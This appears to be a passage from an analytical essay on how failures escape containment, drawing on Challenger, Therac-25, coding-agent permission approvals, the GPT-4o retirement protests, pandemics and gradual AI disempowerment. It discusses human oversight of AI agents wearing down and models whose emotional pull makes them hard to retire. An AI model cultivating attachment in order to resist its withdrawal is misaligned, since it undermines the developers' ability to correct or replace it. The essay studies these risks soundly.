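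NASA engineers repeatedly tried to fix the rings. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added a heat-resistant putty, and their fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan describes damage that appeared, went away on the next launch and came back a few launches later. The second ring held each time, and NASA waived its requirements for the rings so that flights could continue.

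The second ring made people too confident. A backup is needed only when the first barrier has failed, but NASA took each time the second ring held as a sign that it had safety to spare. Leveson and colleagues point out that the two failures were not independent, since the first ring's failure led to the second's. The belief that the second ring would hold in cold weather contributed to the decision to launch. Engineers had warned about the cold, but they did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

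Vaughan explains the Challenger launch decision as "an incremental descent into poor judgment" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*), not as managers knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. Stricter enforcement of procedure would have done little, because the waivers were part of the procedure. It was also hard to tell which warnings mattered. Many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, and the programme would hardly have flown if it had stopped for each one. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after growing used to pieces of foam breaking off during launch. Vaughan attributes that accident to a similar process.

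### Why work drifts towards the boundary

Vaughan explains how a group can move its own standard without noticing. In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a reason why the standard so often moves in the dangerous direction. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the first loses too much money to survive, one that crosses the second gives its staff more work than they can manage, and one that crosses the third has accidents.

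Managers push for more output at lower cost, which moves work away from the financial boundary. Staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves work away from the workload boundary. Both pressures move work towards the safety boundary, and they act every day, whereas a reminder about safety may come only after an accident. No one has to plan this drift, because people vary how they work and keep whatever saves time. It resembles selection in Avida, except that people choose which variants to keep.

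Rasmussen thought that systems with several layers of defence were especially prone to this, because removing one layer has no immediate visible effect. Suppose staff do a job 500 times a year. The job has three independent safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 times, and an accident happens only if all three fail.

| Safeguards in use | Chance of an accident per job | Average wait for an accident |
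|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000 years |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10 weeks |

A worker who skips one safeguard for sensible reasons makes an accident 100 times as likely, but will probably not see one for years. If a colleague elsewhere skips another safeguard for equally sensible reasons, the next accident is only weeks away, and neither may know what the other has done.

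Rasmussen doubted that campaigns for safer behaviour could do more than delay the drift, since the pressures are constant. He preferred to make the boundary visible, so that people could tell when they were near it. In the example, that would mean showing each worker which of the other safeguards were still in use.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) lists six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Some of the patients died and others were seriously injured.

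When the software detected a fault it classed as serious, it stopped the treatment and the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a lesser fault, it only paused the treatment, and the operator could press the "P" key to proceed with the same settings. *The Operator Interface* explains that the operator could do this up to five times before the machine required a reset.

The messages gave operators little reason to hesitate. Some consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic also reported an average of 40 pauses on some days, mostly for doses that were too low. Investigating 40 pauses for ten minutes each would take almost seven hours. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose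 was virtually impossible.

In July 1985 a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, paused five seconds into a treatment, and its display showed that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed "P", as operators usually did after a pause. The machine paused again, and the operator pressed the key three more times before the machine required a reset. A technician found nothing wrong with it. The manufacturer, AECL, later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

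AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected a switch, modified the machines and claimed they were now at least 100,000 times safer. That December, a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, left a woman with red stripes on her hip, but her treatments continued. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged the malfunction until people understood the later accidents.

In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed the wrong treatment mode and quickly corrected it. The software had already begun to set up the machine and missed the correction, so the beam was far too strong. The machine paused with "Malfunction 54", and its display indicated a large underdose. The operator could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, and pressed "P" to resume treatment. The patient had felt something like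 an electric shock and was trying to get up from the table when the second burst hit him, and he died five months later.

According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, the software turned the beam off when it detected a malfunction and turned it back on when the operator gave the command, so it did not override its own pause. If nobody had pressed the key in Tyler, the second burst would not have happened. The pause could not have prevented the first burst, which came before it and was already a massive overdose. The display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, and unfinished treatment is also harmful, so the operators were not reckless to continue.

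AECL's older Therac-20 contained the same software error, but there it was only a nuisance. Separate protective circuits blew a fuse and blocked the beam, and an operator could not bypass a blown fuse by pressing a key.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Users of coding agents now face similarly frequent pauses. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users by default to approve each action. Coding agents plan, so they are not systems without goals, but data on their users show what happens to a safeguard that depends on a person answering the same question repeatedly.

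Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The first two rows of the table come from ordinary use, and the last comes from the trial. A turn lasts from a user's instruction until the agent stops.

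| Measure | Less experience | More experience |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% (experienced users) |
| Dangerous commands that testers refused | about 17% (early in the session) | about 5% (after 50 or more requests) |

Overall, 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the planted dangerous command. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission requests, but that rate is weak evidence by itself because most requests are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands. The trial is better evidence because everyone should have refused the planted command.

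The trial also has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had answered 50 requests before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because a low score for human reviewers supports its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check. It published the trial when it made that change, which lets its agents work for longer without interruption. The data come from one company's product, and outsiders cannot check the usage figures.

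Users also switch the safeguard off. By August 2026, 62% had ever bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Others wrote rules that looked narrow but allowed almost anything. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program also lets it delete files or send data elsewhere.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. That is plausible, but the users who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to stay, so they may always have worked differently. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching, and it comes too late for a command that does its damage in a second. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions by agents that use its models through other companies' software are irreversible, such as sending an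 email to a customer. At that rate, about four in every 500 actions would be irreversible.

People are more careful when they have a real choice to make. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Asking them to approve a few whole plans would probably protect a project better than asking them to approve hundreds of single commands.

### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period (Willison, 2025). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and on 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for paying users.

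People kept GPT-4o running because they liked it or needed it. The model had no plan to survive and took no part in the decision. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work. The posts show that the protest was about more than companionship, though they came from only 381 accounts and so cannot show how most users felt. Lai also found that people objected to having the choice taken from them, an objection that a longer notice period might have eased.

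In a post quoted in *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (Tom's Guide), Altman described the attachment as stronger than what people had felt for earlier kinds of technology. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. This can happen without any intention. A company that trains a model on what users like, as OpenAI had done with the flattering update that April, may also make the model harder to withdraw.

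OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o had something to do with safety, but it was not an emergency measure, so users did not defeat an attempt to contain a dangerous system. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Some of the users who wanted GPT-4o back may have been those this improvement was meant to help.

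GPT-4o's reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share understates users' attachment to GPT-4o, since most people used the free version and could not choose the model. A petition to keep it gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion*, and some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

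Later models kept some of what users had valued in the model. OpenAI wrote that user feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over warmth and enthusiasm. Companies normally respond to customers this way, and a warm tone need not be harmful. But if developers repeatedly carry over whatever users most hate to lose, later models could become increasingly hard to retire without any plan to make them so.

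Software developers kept access to the model for longer. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end of that access. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, which would let anyone run a copy. OpenAI was able to reverse its August 2025 decision and then retire the model anyway because it controlled every copy. If it published the weights, it could no longer withdraw the model from anyone.

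### Workarounds that keep flawed systems safe

Some safety researchers view workarounds much more favourably. One group studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do hazardous work with few accidents. According to Leveson and colleagues, this group holds that safety depends on front-line workers who know the technology in detail and who may have to invent new actions or get around "foolish" rules, especially in a crisis.

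Researchers in resilience engineering distinguish between work as managers imagine it and work as people do it. Nobody can write a procedure for every situation, so staff constantly fill the gaps. In a "work-to-rule" protest, employees do exactly what the rules require and nothing more, and the work slows down or stops. On this view, an investigator who finds a broken rule after an accident has not yet found the cause, because people may have broken the same rule safely every day for years.

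The two sides draw on different cases, and neither set can show how often workarounds help. Accident investigators examine workarounds that ended badly, and workarounds that prevent accidents rarely lead to a report. Researchers chose high-reliability organisations to study because of their good records, so they would have missed places where the same habits caused disasters.

Leveson and colleagues add that the organisations in those studies had more slack than the researchers assumed. Air traffic control is loosely coupled, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send a plane elsewhere. Improvisation is much safer there than at a shuttle launch, which nobody can stop once the boosters have ignited.

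Feedback matters as much as slack. A sailor who tries a quicker way to move an aircraft sees almost at once whether it works. The operator in Tyler got false feedback, because the display reported an underdose after a massive overdose. NASA's engineers could inspect the rings after each flight, but they took the shuttle's return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. When a rule guards against something rare, people who break it usually see no harm, so their experience is a poor guide to the risk.

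A workaround can also keep a system running while hiding its flaws. Therac-25 operators pressed "P" up to 40 times a day, which made an unreliable machine usable and gave the manufacturer less reason to fix it. The Lion Air crew who used the cutout switches did not report doing so. If staff can report workarounds without fear of punishment, engineers can repair the machine or change the rule.

The same conditions determine whether it is sensible to turn off a coding agent's permission requests. If the agent is working on a spare copy of a project and has no access to anything else, the developer can throw the copy away if something goes wrong. If the agent is working on a live customer database, its first mistake could be permanent.

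## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table gives one example of each of the nine kinds of case.

| Case | What started it | How it spread or persisted | What ended it | How long it lasted | Measured harm | What defeated containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one server | Orders continued, and engineers spread the fault | People stopped the orders | 45 minutes | Over $460 million | A limit that could not stop orders |
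| Blackout, 2003 | Trees, while alarms were frozen | Overloads moved to other lines | The grid split apart | 7 minutes, then up to 4 days without power | $4–10 billion in the US | Relays that protected single lines |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty file | The supplier sent it to every machine | Withdrawal, then repair by hand | 78 minutes, then about 10 days | $5.4 billion at large US firms | A check that shared the error |
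| Amazon, 2025 | Two programs clashed | Work timed out and piled up | Engineers cut the load | 14.5 hours | Popular services down | Load |
| Slammer worm, 2003 | Release of the worm | It copied itself | Lack of bandwidth and targets | 90% of targets in 10 minutes | At least 75,000 machines infected | Speed |
| Ofria's Avida experiment | Copying errors | Selection | Ofria changed the filter | Not recorded | None | Variants that passed the test |
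| Grey goo, mirror bacteria | Hypothetical escape | Would copy themselves | No case yet | No case yet | None | Possibly a lack of natural enemies |
| False alarm, 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip | Each alert prompted others | Comparison with the sensors | 33 minutes | None | Nothing: containment held |
| Challenger, 1986 | Damaged O-rings | Reviews accepted the damage | Loss of the shuttle | A series of flights | Seven deaths | NASA's own waivers |

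None of these systems planned a way around a barrier, yet containment failed in seven of the nine cases. This proportion doesn't show how often failures escape containment in general, because contained failures, such as a fault stopped by a fuse, rarely lead to an investigation. Measured harm is also a poor guide to danger, since the false alarm caused none but involved by far the largest stored hazard.

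### The premises against the cases

The claim that a system can harm only what it can already affect holds in every row. Knight's router lost money only through orders it could send, and the programs in Avida never left their simulation. But a minor component can affect a great deal. The chip that failed in 1980 only helped to prepare messages, but its failure led bomber crews to start their engines.

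Worms fit the idea that a failure has to get past barriers to do more harm. The Morris worm, for example, needed a security hole or a password for each machine. CrowdStrike's file and the flattering version of GPT-4o do not fit it, because both arrived as trusted updates. The 2003 blackout does not fit it either, because the barriers helped spread the failure.

MCAS and the Morris worm are the best evidence that only search finds new routes. MCAS could do nothing once the cutout switches were off, and the worm could not find a renamed compiler. But Amazon's backlog overwhelmed a program without finding a new route, and mirror bacteria might get past immune defences without searching for a way through. The weaker claim, that search finds routes much faster than anything else, is consistent with all nine kinds of case.

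Whether a system without goals searches depends on what one counts as part of it. A router, a relay or a chip does not search, but a population of varied copies does, as Ofria found, and so do the people around a machine. The operators who pressed "P" on the Therac-25 and the managers who waived NASA's requirements got past safeguards in ways the hardware could not have found. People are probably the most common reason the premise fails, because nearly all machines have operators and few evolve.

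The premise that people notice and act in time failed most often. It held for the American false alarms, which officers recognised within minutes. Slammer had infected most of its targets, and the Iberian grid had collapsed, before anyone could have agreed on a response. Knight's staff did not understand what they saw, and Amazon's outage continued after its cause was fixed. The Therac-25 accidents continued for 19 months.

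### Pandemics

The highest death toll among these cases is 346, in the two 737 MAX crashes, and the highest cost is about $10 billion, roughly 1% of Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. But failures without an agent have no natural ceiling, as infectious disease shows.

The World Health Organization (WHO) measures a pandemic's toll partly by excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number predicted from earlier trends. WHO's *world health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. The larger figure includes people who died because the pandemic disrupted health care. WHO attributes the 2021 peak of 10.4 million excess deaths to more lethal variants, such as Delta, and to strain on health systems.

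These totals are uncertain. WHO's earlier estimate, in *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), ranged from 13.3 to 16.6 million for 2020 and 2021. But even the reported deaths are about 20,000 times the death toll of the 737 MAX crashes. Older pandemics were worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites 50 to 100 million deaths from the 1918 influenza and says the Black Death killed a third of Europe's population.

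People still disagree about whether the COVID-19 virus first reached humans from animals or through a laboratory accident. The answer matters for preventing the next pandemic, but the virus had no goals in either case. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar distinction. A pandemic that begins with poor monitoring of animals and one that begins with a laboratory release can spread by the same mechanisms, but they result from failures of different safeguards.

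The 1977 H1N1 influenza pandemic is a clearer example of one that people probably started by accident. Geneticists found that the strain closely matched strains from around 1950. Influenza mutates as it spreads, so 27 years of infecting people or animals should have made the virus quite different. The most likely explanation is that it had spent most of that time in a freezer. It may have escaped from a laboratory, or from a trial in which researchers gave people live virus to test a vaccine. The virologist Peter Palese later reported a colleague's account that a trial on military recruits was responsible. Chinese scientists denied at the time that a laboratory was involved, and the genetic evidence cannot distinguish a leak from a trial. The strain's descendants circulated until 2009, when a new H1N1 strain displaced them.

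A standard epidemic model shows what limits the toll. Suppose that nobody is immune at the start and nobody changes their behaviour. The share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz),

where R is its value at the start. If N is the population and f is the share of infected people who die, the number of deaths is

D = f · z · N.

At R = 3, z, the share of people eventually infected, is 94%. In a world of 8 billion people, a disease that killed 1% of those it infected would cause about 75 million deaths, and one that killed 10% would cause about 750 million. The number of hosts and the deadliness of each infection limit the death toll. The virus's lack of a plan does not lower that limit, though people can lower it with vaccines and isolation.

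Pathogens are therefore a counterexample to the general claim that a failure without an agent stays limited, but not to Carlsmith's narrower claim about existential harm. Humanity recovered even from the Black Death. This is only moderately reassuring, because no one would be alive to record a pandemic that killed everyone.

To resemble a pandemic, an AI failure would need a pattern that copies itself, or that people copy, into many systems with the same weakness. It would have to spread widely before anyone recognised the harm, and it would have to injure people or disrupt essential supplies, perhaps through software that runs hospitals or power plants. It would also need hosts that are hard to clear of the pattern. Computers, unlike patients, are usually easy to clear because an administrator can erase one and restore it from a backup.

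Most deployed models do not meet these conditions, since one company often controls every copy. Traits that pass between models through training data come closer, and they would come much closer still if many developers trained openly published models on one another's output and nobody kept a version without those traits.

### Harm with no single event

Every actual failure in the table includes a moment when something visibly went wrong. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an existential catastrophe could instead build up gradually. She defines a decisive risk as an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that causes extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. An accumulative risk consists of many smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a trigger causes a collapse.

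Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and insecure household devices are everywhere. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Somebody planned that cyberattack, so the example does not show that a collapse could happen without an agent, although an accidental blackout might have triggered the collapse instead. Kasirzadeh herself considers a harder objection, that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent decline. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a shock can travel, but it is poor evidence that recovery would be impossible, since annual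 excess deaths had fallen by about two thirds from their peak by 2023.

The philosopher Vredenburgh's argument about hidden fragility is stronger. She compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. As long as a bank in trouble could borrow from others, its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules, so the system weakened without any obvious reason to fix it.

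A simple model shows how little warning such a decline might give. Suppose a system suffers one shock a year and collapses if the shock is larger than its reserve, B. If the shocks have an average size of 1 and follow an exponential distribution, the chance of collapse in a given year is

P = e^(−B).

If the reserve starts at 10 and shrinks by 1 each year, the chance of a collapse in the first six years is about 1%. A system that survives those six years has about a 49% chance of collapsing in the next four. Someone who judged the system by its first six years would probably think it was safe.

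Vredenburgh recommends testing the strength of the whole system, as central banks do when they estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. She also explains why caution is hard to apply to one decision at a time. If each of 1,000 uses of AI independently adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the combined chance is nearly 10%, but no single use looks dangerous enough to forbid.

Humanity might also lose control without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary competition could cause this even if no AI system seeks power. It claims that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of US output goes to labour, and governments depend on taxpayers and on soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, firms that keep human workers will lose to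 firms that do not. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens, much like some states that live on oil revenue.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or defining event behind it. Companies and governments make plans, but this outcome can occur without any of them wanting it.

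The argument challenges the premise about people in a different way from Knight or Slammer. People might have years to notice what was happening, but their strikes, votes and spending would gradually have less effect. Repairs could also shift the problem elsewhere. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, a state supports people who have lost their jobs, which replaces their income but makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

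In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts describe feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out the conflict and collective action that could slow or reverse them. This is a serious objection, especially to gradual disempowerment, because people who expect to lose their jobs or political influence have a strong reason to organise while they still have power.

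He overstates it slightly. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why states, markets and culture might fail to keep one another in check. But neither account estimates how strong the opposition would be, so neither can show that the decline would continue. Opposition might not make things safer either. Jedlička thinks that people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI could cause severe disruption, and the users who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted to keep a model that its maker had withdrawn.

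### Could limited failures combine?

Avin and colleagues divide a global catastrophe into damage to a system that people depend on for survival, a way for the damage to spread worldwide, and a failure to prevent or limit it. The damage may spread through replicators, networks that people have built, or natural processes such as winds and ocean currents. These can combine, as when an infected traveller boards a plane.

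Most of the nine kinds of case lacked at least one of these elements. The 2003 blackout damaged a vital system but could not spread beyond the connected grid. CrowdStrike's file reached computers around the world, but people could repair them before the disruption threatened many lives. A faulty update that disabled the computers controlling power grids in many countries could be worse than either, because it would cause blackouts around the world and technicians might need electricity to repair the computers.

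Such combinations are rare if the failures are independent. Two independent failures that are each present 1% of the time would overlap for about 53 minutes a year. If one is present for 20% of the time that the other is, the overlap rises to about 17.5 hours. Shared suppliers, shared power and overworked repair staff make failures more likely to coincide.

The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant combined an earthquake and tsunami with failures of engineering and regulation. Avin and colleagues point out that the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had to promote it. The disaster remained local, which fits Carlsmith's point that contamination does not try to spread. Several barriers can therefore fail together without causing a global catastrophe if nothing carries the damage further.

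Avin and colleagues' framework is more useful for choosing defences than for predicting disasters, because they do not estimate how likely any combination is. They note that ways to produce food without sunlight would help after an asteroid strike, a volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war. Similarly, a hospital that can work for a week without its computers is better prepared for a worm, a bad update or a cyberattack.

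### When a ceiling holds

A failure without an agent can have a low ceiling, but the ceiling depends mostly on the system's surroundings. Suppose a fault causes n failures at once, each failure does an average amount of harm h, and R is constant and below 1. If targets do not run out, the average total harm is

H = n · h/(1 − R).

| Failures at the start | Harm per failure | R | Average total harm |
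|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 0.5 | $2,000 |
| 1 | $1,000 | 0.99 | $100,000 |
| 8.5 million | $1,000 | 0.5 | $17 billion |
| 1 | $1 trillion | 0 | $1 trillion |

Keeping the maximum damage low requires little stored hazard, because a single failure can be catastrophic if it releases something like a nuclear arsenal. It also requires diverse components, so that one bad file cannot start millions of failures at once. R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, has to be well below 1 because it is hard to measure and can rise under stress.

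The formula also assumes that R stays constant, so the ceiling lasts only if selection among varied copies cannot raise R.

Finally, people have to be able and willing to stop the system. They need a switch that works without the system's help and takes effect before the damage becomes irreversible. They also need to be able to manage without the system for a while, or they will hesitate to use the switch. Willingness is harder to maintain than the switch, because people tend to depend on a system that has run safely for years and see little reason to practise turning it off.

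A spam filter at one company easily meets these conditions. The company may lose some emails if the filter fails, and its staff can turn the filter off. Suppose a supplier then adapts the same filter to screen out hoax calls to emergency services in forty countries. Each week the supplier builds the next version from whichever variants scored best on its own test, and only the supplier can switch the filter off. The filter still has no goals, and one failed copy does not cause another to fail, so R is zero. But one bad version could block genuine calls in all forty countries at once.
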